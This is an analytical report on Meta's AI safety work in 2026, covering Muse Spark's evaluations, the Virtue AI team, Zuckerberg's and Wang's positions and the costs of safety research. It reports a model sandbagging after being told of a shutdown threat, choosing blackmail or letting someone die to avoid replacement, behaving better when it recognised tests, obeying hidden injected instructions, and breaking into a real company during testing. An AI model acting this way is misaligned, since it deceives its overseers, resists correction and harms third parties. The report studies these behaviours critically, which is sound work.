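Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk moderate or lower even without safeguards. The model solved 65.4% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. It completed none of ten simulated attacks on networks of several computers. Without Meta AI's filters, it complied with 68.8% of requests to manipulate people into actions such as giving up information. The filters reduced that to 0.4% or less.

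The filters also blocked some legitimate requests. Muse Spark wrongly refused 11% of harmless questions about computer security, and Meta AI refused 30% in its default mode. Meta gave up some usefulness for safety, though the loss was small for the company because few of its users are security engineers.

### Loss of control

Meta also rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower, mainly because Muse Spark is not very good at AI research. It won a medal in 15.8% of attempts at 30 machine-learning competitions, below the 60% that Meta had set as its level of concern. The model had 24 hours for each task but stopped after about four on average.

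A low score could also mean that the model was deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging and would make a dangerous model look harmless. Meta looked for sandbagging on chemistry and biology questions. It first told Muse Spark to do badly on these but answer general knowledge questions normally. The model's general knowledge score fell by less than one percentage point, while its chemistry and biology score fell by 32 points, or 37 when Meta told it that someone was watching. However, another AI system that read the model's written reasoning caught over 90% of the cases of successful sandbagging, even when the model was told to hide it.

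Meta then raised the stakes but no longer asked the model to underperform. At the highest of three levels, it told Muse Spark that Meta had shut down earlier versions for knowing too much and would shut this one down too. The average score fell by 3.6 points, with statistically significant drops on two of six sets of questions. In 15.2% of its answers, the model reasoned about hiding or limiting its abilities. Meta calls this "emerging evidence" of self-directed sandbagging, but judged the risk contained because the model did not do this in ordinary tests. Meta did not run the same experiment on the machine-learning competitions, where a low score counted in the model's favour.

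The most worrying result came from a test called Agentic Misalignment. In the test, a model runs a fictional company's email and learns that the company plans to replace it or change its goal. It can accept this or prevent it through blackmail, espionage or letting someone die. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

Meta's framework gives 50% as an illustrative limit for this test, without explaining why it chose that figure. Muse Spark's result was just under the limit, with a margin of error from about 43% to 52.5%, so the true rate could be above it. The limit applies only to models that reach certain levels of ability, and Meta judged that Muse Spark had not. Still, a limit that lets a model choose blackmail or worse almost half the time is hard to defend when two competitors score zero. Meta points out that the scenarios are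 artificial, that they leave the model no ethical way to keep its goal, and that Meta AI did not have this kind of autonomy.

### A model that knows it is being tested

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined Muse Spark before Meta published its report and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. According to Meta, the model often called the scenarios "alignment tests", named organisations such as Apollo, and reasoned that it should behave well because someone was testing its safety.

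Such awareness can make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of situations it believes are real but in only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 7.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30%), about a quarter of the true rate. To correct the error, they would need to know both how often the model recognised a test and how that changed its behaviour.

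Apollo told Meta that its results neither confirmed nor ruled out that the model's awareness of being tested had influenced its underperformance in Apollo's tests.

Meta therefore ran its own analysis, using an AI classifier to search Muse Spark's written reasoning for suggestions that it was being tested. The classifier flagged 17.6% of samples from published tests but only 1.0% of those from Meta's internal tests. (The report's summary gives 19.8% and 2.0%.) Muse Spark's training data may have included material about the published tests, or the internal tests may be more realistic.

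Meta then compared the answers in which Muse Spark voiced suspicion that it was being tested with the rest. Meta's summary reports an effect in 3 of 20 evaluations, but the 20 include some in which the model showed no awareness of being tested. Meta made the comparison in ten evaluations, and three showed a significant difference. In all three, the model's answers were better when it voiced suspicion. For example, in a test of whether a model admits that it cannot know something, Muse Spark was right 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% when it did not.

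That difference does not prove that awareness caused the good behaviour, because an odd question might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. The analysis could also underestimate the effect of awareness, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Meta acknowledges both problems and calls the analysis preliminary. A better experiment would give the model an obviously artificial version and a realistic version of the same scenario and compare its behaviour.

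In deciding to release Muse Spark, Meta relied on the tests of dangerous abilities, where it found almost no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The highest rate of suspicion in the chemistry and biology tests was 2.1%. This is a reasonable defence of the weapons assessment, where Meta had in any case assumed the worse result and added safeguards. It is less convincing for loss of control, because Apollo found the problem in tests of how a model behaves. When Meta directly asked Muse Spark whether a task was a test, the model recognised 66% of the loss-of-control tasks, twice the share for chemistry and biology.

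Meta was more confident in its announcement of 8 April, writing that its evaluations "confirm" that the model lacks the autonomy to pose such risks. The announcement did not mention Apollo. In the report, Meta concedes that a sophisticated enough model could make a whole set of tests look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

### Closed weights and later versions

With Muse Spark, Meta also stopped releasing the weights of its best models. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls the model a clean break from Llama, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models. *Life After Llama*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats the change as a move away from Meta's whole open-weights strategy.

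Keeping the weights private makes the safeguards much more effective. People who download a model can run it without the filters and train it to stop refusing. With Muse Spark, that would raise the compliance rate for manipulation requests from 0.4% to at least 68.8%. Meta explicitly assumed in its safety assessment that users do not have the weights, so the assessment would not justify releasing Muse Spark openly. For an open release, the framework would require Meta to update its report and consider attackers who retrain the model.

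Because Muse Spark's weights are closed, outsiders cannot examine the model for themselves and mostly have to trust Meta and the organisations it invites. If Meta had released the weights, as it did with Llama, any university could have repeated the blackmail test or studied how the model recognises evaluations. Keeping the weights closed also does little to limit access to dangerous knowledge if a free model already does about as well on the weapons tasks.

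Meta's later *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, and concludes that the risk levels stay the same. In July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's evaluation report for that version includes interviews with the model about its training and deployment.

Zuckerberg said Meta's focus was now on "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost", according to Fortune (2026). An agentic model acts on a user's behalf, for instance by sending email or running code. In April, Meta had excused the weak results on hidden instructions and self-preservation partly on the grounds that Meta AI could not yet do much of this. That justification weakens as Meta gives its models more ability to act for users.

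### Outside assessments

The best-known outside grade comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. Meta received a D in the December 2025 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index*. The institute gathers evidence from public documents and an optional questionnaire for companies, and a panel of independent experts grades each company in several areas.

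The index is a useful check on what companies claim, but it measures disclosure at least as much as safety. A careful company will score badly if it publishes nothing, and publishing a long policy may earn a company a better score than its conduct deserves. The panel is small, its grades depend on judgement, and the institute that chooses the questions has a political aim. The December grade also came four months before Meta's new framework and the Muse Spark report, both of which would probably improve Meta's score whether or not its models became safer.

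Tests of the model itself are more informative. Gray Swan, a security company, found Muse Spark more vulnerable to hidden instructions than the other models it evaluated. Human testers from outside Meta found a handful of ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. Meta also used PropensityBench, which measures how models behave in high-stakes scenarios. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* presents Meta's use of the test as a success for academic research. The university built the test with researchers at Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, so the test was not fully independent of Meta.

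### Research or compliance testing?

Most of the Muse Spark report is compliance testing, in which Meta measured one product against a standard it had set and recorded that the product passed. Some of this work is now legally required. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, report to the state on catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and protect whistleblowers. Meta's new framework provides for all three.

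Parts of the report are research because they produced knowledge that applies beyond one model. The gap between results on published and internal tests suggests that every laboratory should keep some of its tests secret. Muse Spark underperformed more when it had information about a monitor, although Meta's researchers had expected it to be more cautious. Neither result helped Meta sell the model, and the company could have left out Apollo's finding.

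Other laboratories can use some of the methods. Meta published many of the prompts from its sandbagging and monitoring experiments. It has also released tools such as CyberSecEval, from the same Purple Llama project as Llama Guard, and LlamaFirewall, which scans a model's inputs for hidden instructions and checks its reasoning for signs that it has been misled. The weapons tasks remain private, so nobody else can repeat the assessment that mattered most for the release.

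Meta published far less about the harms for which it has been in court. It reports how often Meta AI refuses a question about a pathogen in several languages, but not how often the chatbot still has romantic conversations with children. Meta tested the chatbot against its content policies, which cover child safety, but writes that it does "not provide quantitative results" for these tests.

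## Safety hires, incidents and public positions in 2026

In Meta's April tests, Muse Spark was far more likely than competing models to obey malicious instructions hidden in material it read. A chatbot that makes this mistake may give a strange answer, but an agent with access to someone's email could forward that person's messages to a stranger. Meta was planning personal agents of this kind, and in June 2026 it hired a team that specialised in agent safety.

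### The Virtue AI team

Virtue AI was a start-up that sold tools for testing and protecting AI systems. On 25 June, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported that its co-founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, were joining MSL with other members of the team. An internal post obtained by Axios said that keeping Meta's products and agents safe and trustworthy was "foundational". Meta did not disclose the terms. It hired the people instead of buying the company, an approach it had also taken in March with Dreamer, a start-up that helped people build agents.

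Virtue AI's tools covered more than Llama Guard, which checks one conversation at a time. Suppose a company gives an agent permission to read customer records, create spreadsheets and share files. Each action is harmless on its own, but a malicious email could trick the agent into doing all three in a row and publishing the customer list online. A guard against this has to follow the whole sequence of actions. *独家解读丨为什么是 Virtue AI？*, published on 14 July by the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, describes tools for monitoring agents as they worked and for automated red-teaming before launch.

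The Leiphone article is the source closest to the researchers' own account, although it is sympathetic to Li and appeared before the team left. Meta was already a Virtue AI customer when the two sides began discussing the move. The team considered whether it would keep its research freedom and stay together, what would happen to its existing customers, and whether it would influence Meta's core systems or be sidelined. Other companies were also interested, but according to Leiphone, the team chose Meta because the company's plans for agents and its security needs matched the team's experience.

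Li also wanted companies to have internal red teams work alongside developers throughout a project, and outside red teams provide an independent view before important releases. One analyst had recommended a similar combination when Meta broke up RAI in 2023.

Axios reported that two of the founders, Li and Song, would report to Nat Friedman, who had taken charge of MSL's product group in 2025, and that the third, Koyejo, would report to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. Some other reports placed all three in FAIR, including Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops For Fourth Session*, which cited the same internal post. The Axios version is probably right because it is more detailed and first-hand. Song's role may also have gone beyond security, since *'The goal is not to replace humans'* (Hale, 2026) introduced her as Meta's new vice president of AI research.

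On 2 October, 99 days after the Axios report, Ashley Gold (2026) revealed in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting the team go. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told her that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. He said MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* reports that all three founders and other members of the team left. None of the three appears to have given a public account of the exit.

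"Work styles" could mean many things. The researchers may have wanted more time for tests than the product managers would allow, which would be a worrying reason for the split. Or they may have wanted to publish more, found it hard to work in Meta's small teams, or not got on with their new managers. Meta's explanation is plausible because such hires often fail, but Meta ended the arrangement and had a reason to make the split sound harmless.

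Another suspicion is that Song's opinions led to her departure. SBS, a South Korean broadcaster, notes that she had recently co-written a paper with academics and research executives from leading AI companies. The paper warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could lead to human extinction. Zuckerberg had complained in August about talk of doom in the industry. But no report links the paper to her departure, and Alexandr Wang, the head of MSL, published a rather similar warning seven weeks after her exit became public.

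The departures do not necessarily mean that Meta was losing interest in safety in particular. In September, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the exit of a senior TBD Lab researcher who was one of the highest-paid employees in the technology industry. Meta was evidently having trouble keeping people even in the group it favoured most. Showing that it had cut safety research would require the number of people working on safety at MSL before June and after October, and Meta has published neither figure.

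The episode shows that Meta could not keep a specialist safety team for even four months. Agent security takes time to build into a product because the guard needs access to every tool the agent can use. Even if Meta kept all the team's code, it lost the people who understood it best. Outside researchers may hesitate to accept a similar offer from Meta.

It is unclear who now leads alignment and safety at MSL. Reports of the exit name no successor, and the Virtue AI founders may never have held that job, since, as far as is known, they reported to the heads of products and FAIR. Meta's April framework provides for a Director of Alignment and Risk under Wang, who approves model releases. Wang therefore has formal responsibility, even if someone else does the daily work.

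### A test that reached a real company

On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test run by Irregular, an independent firm that examines how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Hadas Gold, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had accidentally given the model access to the internet. The model then exploited a vulnerability in a real company's service.

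The Information, which broke the story, reported that the model also made changes inside the company's systems. Citing the same report, Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* adds that the model was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July. Meta did not name the company. It said it was investigating and promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

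Irregular said the model had neither broken out of a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) nor done anything sophisticated. It blamed the same fault in its test environment that had affected Anthropic. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) describes that fault. Testers had told Anthropic's Claude models to complete a "capture the flag" exercise, which involves breaking into a practice system to find hidden data. The models took everything they could reach to be part of the exercise, but an open connection gave them access to the real internet. They got into three organisations' systems, mostly by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

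If Meta's model made the same mistake, it was doing what the testers had asked but against the wrong target, so the incident is poor evidence that it was trying to escape human control. The incident is still a safety failure, because a real company suffered an intrusion and the people running the test did not prevent it.

It also complicates the problem of evaluation awareness. In a hacking exercise, a model that thinks it is being tested has a reason to attack, and it may do real damage if it is wrong. Training models to recognise tests better would prevent some of these accidents but make their results on alignment tests even harder to trust. Cutting the test environment off from the internet avoids this trade-off, although a source told Hadas Gold that some tests include limited internet access to imitate real threats.

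The breach does not prove that Meta underestimated Muse Spark's cyber risk in April, when it rated that risk moderate or lower. Version 1.1 was newer than the model rated in April and better at acting as an agent. Meta's framework is also about catastrophic attacks, whereas breaking into one poorly protected service may require little skill. Details of the vulnerability would help outsiders judge how much skill the breach required, and Meta has reason to include them in the retrospective.

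Meta learned of the breach from Irregular. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A review that large matters because such accidents can be very rare. If only three of those runs had reached a real organisation, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. A company that leaves this checking to its contractor depends on the contractor to notice and report its own mistakes.

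OpenAI disclosed a similar accident at Irregular the day before Meta did, so three of the largest AI developers had trouble with tests run by the same firm. An outside evaluator gives a company a more independent view of its model, but if most companies hire the same one, a single faulty setup can affect them all.

### The Muse delay and the White House accord

Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant and a family of models, on 8 September. Zuckerberg wrote that month that the company had delayed the release for several months to work on safety and security, as Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* reports. He added that Meta had delayed it without first asking other laboratories to wait, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*.

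Suppose ten million people each have an agent that reads 20 web pages a day, and one page in 100,000 contains malicious instructions. The agents would then read 2,000 malicious pages a day. If they obeyed at Muse Spark's April rate of 11.7%, attackers would hijack about 234 of them daily. At the 0.2% that Meta measured for Claude Opus 4.6, the number would be four. A few months is a short wait for an improvement of that size, even though Meta was trying to catch up with its competitors and lost users with each month of delay.

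The only evidence of why Meta delayed the launch comes from Zuckerberg and Wang. In the posts that the press quoted, neither gave the original launch date or said which faults Meta had fixed. Companies also postpone models that do not work well enough, as Meta did with Behemoth in 2025. Safety and quality may both have been reasons for this delay, since an agent that strangers can hijack is also a bad product. The delay is good evidence that Meta will wait when safety and product quality require the same work, but weaker evidence that it will wait when a safer product would be less popular.

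On 29 September, Meta signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence with five other technology companies. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No law compels the companies to keep these promises. Meta's proposed settlement with the states over teenagers goes further on enforcement, because its auditor can take complaints directly to attorneys general.

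Wang later called Meta "a leader on the SI Accords". SBS's account of the discussions that autumn is less flattering to Zuckerberg. It reports, without naming a source, that he told President Trump he opposed a self-regulatory body for the industry, and that this helped to end the plan. Both accounts can be true, because a company may willingly adopt its own controls and still refuse to let a body that includes its competitors influence its launch dates.

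### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg had explained his general position in *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August, five days after Meta disclosed the hacking incident. He wrote that it was "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". He proposed three principles for superintelligence: it should empower individuals, it should be used mainly for invention, and safety should rest on a balance of power.

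*Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026) summarises Zuckerberg's argument that no single superintelligent system could represent everyone, because people disagree about what is good, and that whoever controlled such a system could impose their values on everyone else. He therefore wants many people, companies and governments to have advanced AI, so that they and their systems can restrain one another. He acknowledges that AI could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and that increasingly autonomous systems might escape human control. To address the loss of control, he proposes having several competing systems and directing most computing power towards people's goals.

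Whether this would work depends on how well the systems can restrain each other. Suppose ten companies each run a system with a 2% chance per year of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes in a given year is about 18%. If the other nine can contain it, the world is safer than it would be with a single system that nothing else could stop. But if one escape is enough to cause a catastrophe, a catastrophe is about nine times as likely in any year as it would be with one system. The systems may also share the same faults, because the companies use similar training methods, and then the other nine couldn't be relied on to contain an escape.

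The argument is more convincing for computer security than for biology. A model that finds a weakness in a program can help the program's owner repair it the same day, but making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than releasing a pathogen. According to the El Universal opinion column *La doctrina Zuckerberg de la superinteligencia personal*, Zuckerberg's approach requires defensive abilities to match or exceed offensive ones. Zuckerberg did not show that they would in every field.

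A recent incident does support his case for open models. The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents in July. Closed commercial tools, including Claude, treated the attack logs as potentially malicious. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Anthropic and other critics answer that attackers can use open models just as freely.

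Meta acted on Zuckerberg's argument the day he published it by releasing Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model that runs on a personal computer. Griffin and Wagner report in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that Meta also intended to release the weights for a version of Muse Spark. Under its own framework, Meta would first have to update its April safety assessment, which did not cover an open release.

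Fortune (2026) quotes Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, who agreed with Zuckerberg about the value of open AI for defence. But Lane said only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed. Giving billions of people an assistant each distributes AI in one sense, but it does little to distribute power if one company trains and runs them all. Releasing open weights addresses this objection better than offering a free app, because people can keep using and changing a downloaded model even if Meta objects.

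According to El Universal's column, Zuckerberg also promised that an independent board would decide on model releases and that Meta would give the government intermediate versions of its models before launch. The board could be a substantial change, because the April framework left the decision to Wang. Its independence would depend on who appoints it, and Zuckerberg controls the votes that elect Meta's directors. Early access to the models would give security agencies some time to prepare. However, Sunnetci notes that Zuckerberg wanted governments and developers to work together on weaknesses in critical infrastructure without delaying new models.

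Zuckerberg would make AI widely available by combining free access for everyone with auctions for intensive use of computing power, according to El Universal's column. He did not mention Meta's advertising business, which pays for its computing power today and had just earned $59.36 billion in a single quarter. PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the statement's 6,542 words and none of "advertising".

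### His case against an industry-wide slowdown

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to develop the most advanced models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Zuckerberg replied on X that companies already had good reasons to make their models safe. People would not want agents that did something other than what they asked, he wrote, and "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." He added that companies faced heavy liability if their models caused harm, and concluded that each developer could choose a suitable pace for itself.

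This argument is serious when applied to faults that customers can see. If an agent books the wrong flight or reveals private messages, its owner will complain or switch, and Meta will lose business. The incentive is weaker when the owner likes the fault. Muse Spark often gave sycophantic answers in Meta's tests, and many people enjoy hearing that they are right. The incentive disappears when the agent harms someone other than its owner. A scammer wants an agent that always obeys him, and his victims have no say in which one he buys.

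Customers also cannot judge a fault that has not appeared yet. A model that behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity to do harm may satisfy its owner for years. Liability could fill some of these gaps, but courts usually act after the damage, and even a very large company could not pay for a catastrophe. Amodei and others had these cases in mind when they asked for more time.

Zuckerberg also called outside evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted a larger and more diverse group of them. The Irregular incidents had exposed a dependence on a few such firms, which a larger group would reduce. He said Meta would commit "the significant majority" of its computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little human help, and suggested that other laboratories could do the same.

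Limiting computing power makes sense, because an AI system that does research needs chips for its experiments. But a limit set as a share of the company's total is loose when the company is growing fast. If Meta had a million chips and used 30% for research, that would be 300,000 chips. If it doubled its total the next year and kept the same share, it would have 600,000 research chips, doubling the computing power available for self-improvement while still keeping its promise.

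Meta may also have to give up less than a competitor would to keep the promise. It needs a great many chips to serve its billions of users, regardless of its views on self-improvement. A smaller laboratory with fewer customers would have to give up a larger part of its research to reach the same share. The proposal may still be a good one, but it would be easier to assess if Meta published the share and explained what counts as serving people, since training the next Muse model could be classified either way.

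### Wang's warning

Wang had supported Zuckerberg in September and called racing towards self-improvement "one of the riskiest pathways" to losing control of powerful models. On 22 November he published a longer and more alarming essay on X, prompted by an Anthropic mathematician's claim the day before to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, notes that mathematicians were still checking the proof.

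Wang's first example was an OpenAI model that in December 2024 solved some of the hardest problems from a school mathematics competition. He thought these problems demanded more intellectual ability than most people's daily work, which AI systems still could not do because they lacked context and practical know-how. Over the next two years, developers supplied much of what was missing, and the models became good at programming, hacking and acting as agents. Wang expected the same to happen in research. He wrote that most researchers would agree that AI research is much less demanding than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, so the models would be intelligent enough to automate all of it.

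The comparison is weaker than it looks, even if the proof is correct. A mathematician can check each step of an argument at a desk, whereas an AI researcher may have to train a model for weeks to learn whether an idea works. Greater intelligence would help the researcher choose better experiments, but the supply of chips would still limit how many she could run. Wang partly conceded this by listing "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" as the remaining gaps. His argument does not show whether closing them would take one year or ten.

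He went further than Zuckerberg on control. TheWrap quotes him as saying it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of fully unconstrained self-improvement or a superintelligence a thousand times as capable as people. He called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is to make it safe. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and wanted the whole industry to do something "meaningfully different" from what it was doing.

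Zuckerberg and Wang agree that people should stay in charge and that racing towards self-improvement is dangerous. But Zuckerberg argued in September that commercial incentives, liability and each company's own judgement were adequate, while Wang now thinks the industry's default path is leading somewhere bad. Companies seem unlikely to all leave that path if each sets its own pace. Wang did not call for a ban or a pause in the passages the press quoted, and he did not say which different actions he meant.

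He came closest to an answer in a second post the next day, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. He acknowledged that leaders of other laboratories had already said much of what he had written, and said his own point was that "this path is not inevitable". He cited the Muse delay, the White House accord and Zuckerberg's proposal on computing power as evidence of Meta's leadership. He also wrote that Meta was investing more in safety every day, but gave no figure. Wang runs the division that trains Meta's models, so he could publish that figure, along with the share of its computing power that goes to automated AI research.

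## Does advertising funding explain what happened?

Meta's advertising income could either sustain its research or constrain it. On the first view, which might be called the patronage view, a company with large and dependable profits can pay researchers whose work produces nothing to sell, as AT&T did for decades at Bell Labs with income from its American telephone monopoly. If this view is right, Meta's research should hold steady or grow while advertising profits grow, and suffer when they fall. On the second, the hostage view, an advertising company supports research only if the research does not interfere with engagement or the core business. Research on ranking, ads and users should then suffer even in good years, while work on other subjects should be fairly safe.

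Both views can be true, because the patronage view is about what Meta can afford and the hostage view is about what it wants to know. FAIR's first decade fits the patronage view, and so does the closure of the Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, two months after Meta reported its first fall in revenue. But growing revenue did not protect researchers, since Meta broke up RAI when its revenue was growing again and cut about 600 jobs in MSL in a year when advertising revenue rose by 22%.

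The best evidence that advertising funding explains what happened is that Meta limited how much revenue it would lose by blocking scam ads. Advertising is a much weaker explanation for what happened to the protein biologists and most of FAIR, because their work did not threaten user engagement.

### What a safety group would cost

Meta does not publish what it spends on safety research, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The table below gives three estimates for a group of 100 people. Meta reported total costs of $117.69 billion for 2025 and had 78,865 employees at year end, or about $1.5 million per employee. That average includes the cost of running data centres, so $2 million for a specialist's pay and overheads is a reasonable middle assumption. The high estimate allows for the very high pay of recent AI recruits and for large experiments. The capital expenditure figures, $72.2 billion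 in 2025 and up to $145 billion planned for 2026, come from Hong (2026), *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year*.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay and overheads per person (assumed) | $1 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Computing for the whole group (assumed) | $50 million | $300 million | $1 billion |
| Total per year | $150 million | $500 million | $2 billion |
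| Share of 2025 revenue | 0.07% | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| Share of 2025 capital expenditure | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Share of the most Meta plans to spend in 2026 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

On the middle estimate, Meta takes in enough revenue to cover the group's annual cost in about 22 hours, and Reality Labs loses that amount in under ten days. In January 2026, Meta expected capital expenditure of at least $115 billion for the year, according to The Indian Express' *Meta Forecasts Spending of at Least $115 Billion This Year* (2026). By October it had raised that minimum to $135 billion, and the $20 billion increase would fund the group for 40 years.

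These comparisons are slightly unfair to the managers of 2023, when Meta was smaller and had just had a bad year. Even then, $500 million would have been 1.8% of the $28.1 billion Meta spent on capital expenditure that year. RAI was also only about a quarter the size of the group in the table.

Meta has less cash to spare now. It spent 24% of its revenue on capital expenditure in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $181.7 billion, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), and Meta expects another $73 billion to $76 billion in the last quarter. Its planned capital expenditure for 2026 is more than half of the year's expected revenue. In the third quarter, free cash flow (the cash left from operations after capital expenditure) was negative $2.1 billion, as Gerut reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*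 (2026). The middle estimate would add $125 million a quarter to that shortfall. Meta could easily cover this, since it held $82.45 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

Financial pressure can nevertheless hurt a team that costs very little. Meta had 66,775 employees at the end of September, 12,090 fewer than nine months earlier. When a company shrinks that fast, a safety team is likely to lose people too unless a senior leader exempts it. Meta's leaders could protect a group they considered essential, as they did when they exempted TBD Lab from the October 2025 cuts.

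### What was scarce instead

Shortages of chips and of time before launches probably limited safety research more than a shortage of money did. A budget of $300 million pays for a lot of computing over a year, but a team that needs chips next week has to take them from someone else's experiment, and a larger budget does not postpone a launch.

Acting on research can also cost far more than doing it. Suppose the group finds that a change to Instagram's ranking makes some users miserable, and fixing it reduces advertising revenue by 1%. Based on 2025 figures, Meta would lose $1.96 billion a year, about four times the middle estimate of the whole group's cost. The hostage view is most convincing in cases like this, because Meta could fear what researchers might recommend even if it didn't mind paying their salaries.

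AI research and advertising increasingly overlap at Meta, which also makes patronage less likely. In October 2026, chief financial officer Susan Li said AI investments were already producing substantial extra advertising revenue by raising engagement and improving recommendations, according to ABC Color. She expected MSL's technology to create new sources of income. Hong writes that Zuckerberg has several in mind, including business agents and possibly the sale of computing power.

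A patron can fund research that takes decades to produce a discovery, or never produces one. But Meta's leaders have told investors to expect a return on MSL, so a researcher there who cannot say how her work contributes to that return is in a weaker position than she would have been at FAIR in 2015.

### Rival explanations

Several explanations do not depend on advertising. They make different predictions, which helps to test them.

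| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Competition in generative AI | Reorganisations soon after a rival pulls ahead or one of Meta's own models fails. Slow work loses out whether or not it threatens ads, and companies without ads make similar cuts. |
| Zuckerberg's control | Units grow and shrink with his interests, quickly and without pressure from other shareholders. |
| Leaders' beliefs about AI risk | The company studies the dangers its leaders take seriously and neglects the others. |
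| Weak legal duties | Safety work lasts where a court or a statute requires it, and remains optional elsewhere. |
| A general decline of corporate science | Long-term research shrinks in many industries. Applied work on safety suffers less. |

Competition explains the timing best. Meta created the GenAI group three months after the launch of ChatGPT and sent most of RAI's staff there in November 2023. It founded MSL less than three months after Llama 4 disappointed developers, then cut jobs in its older AI groups while still hiring for TBD Lab. But competition with ChatGPT cannot explain the earlier changes. Facebook directed Quiñonero's team towards bias in 2018, and Meta put FAIR under Reality Labs and closed the Responsible Innovation team in 2022, months before ChatGPT launched.

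In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called the company's first frontier model. If research came under pressure because Meta had fallen behind, catching up might make the company a little more patient with it. But Meta may stay just as impatient if Zuckerberg thinks rivals are weeks away from overtaking it.

Zuckerberg's control of Meta helps to explain how quickly its priorities change. Gerut reports that the company is now moving some of Reality Labs' money to AI. But his control would explain almost any decision equally well, including keeping RAI and doubling its budget, so it doesn't show his reasons for breaking up the team.

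Leaders' beliefs better explain the history of frontier risk research. LeCun's doubts probably discouraged such work at FAIR, but Wang thought differently before he came to Meta. In March 2025 he published a paper on superintelligence and national security with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, in which they discussed the loss of human control as one of the dangers. Meta added loss of control to its framework ten months after Wang took charge of MSL and just over three months after LeCun left.

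This sequence suggests a connection, but California's law on large AI developers also took effect in January 2026, between LeCun's departure and the new framework. The law might have led Meta to make much the same change even under a chief AI officer who did not take superintelligence seriously. Beliefs about superintelligence also have little to do with fairness in housing ads, so they cannot explain much of what happened to RAI.

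The law explains which of RAI's work lasted. A court required Meta to correct the delivery of housing ads, and the system for doing so outlived RAI, while most product teams had never had to use the team's other tools. But the law protected that other work about as little in 2018, when Facebook expanded the team, as in 2023, when Meta broke it up. The law therefore does little to explain why Meta changed course, though it does explain why nobody could stop the breakup.

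FAIR's history also resembles a much older trend. The innovation economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found that large companies moved away from science between 1980 and 2006. Company scientists published less in a range of industries, and the value attributable to scientific research fell, while the value of patents held steady. They concluded that companies still wanted the results of science but were less willing to maintain the capacity to produce it. Wang's description of FAIR as an "innovation engine" for MSL fits that conclusion well.

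The trend is still an incomplete explanation. Technology companies built large AI research laboratories in the 2010s, against this trend, and FAIR was one of them. Unlike AT&T, which lost its monopoly, Meta kept the income that paid for its laboratory, and it was getting richer while FAIR lost influence. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta had not broken antitrust law by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, according to The Indian Express.

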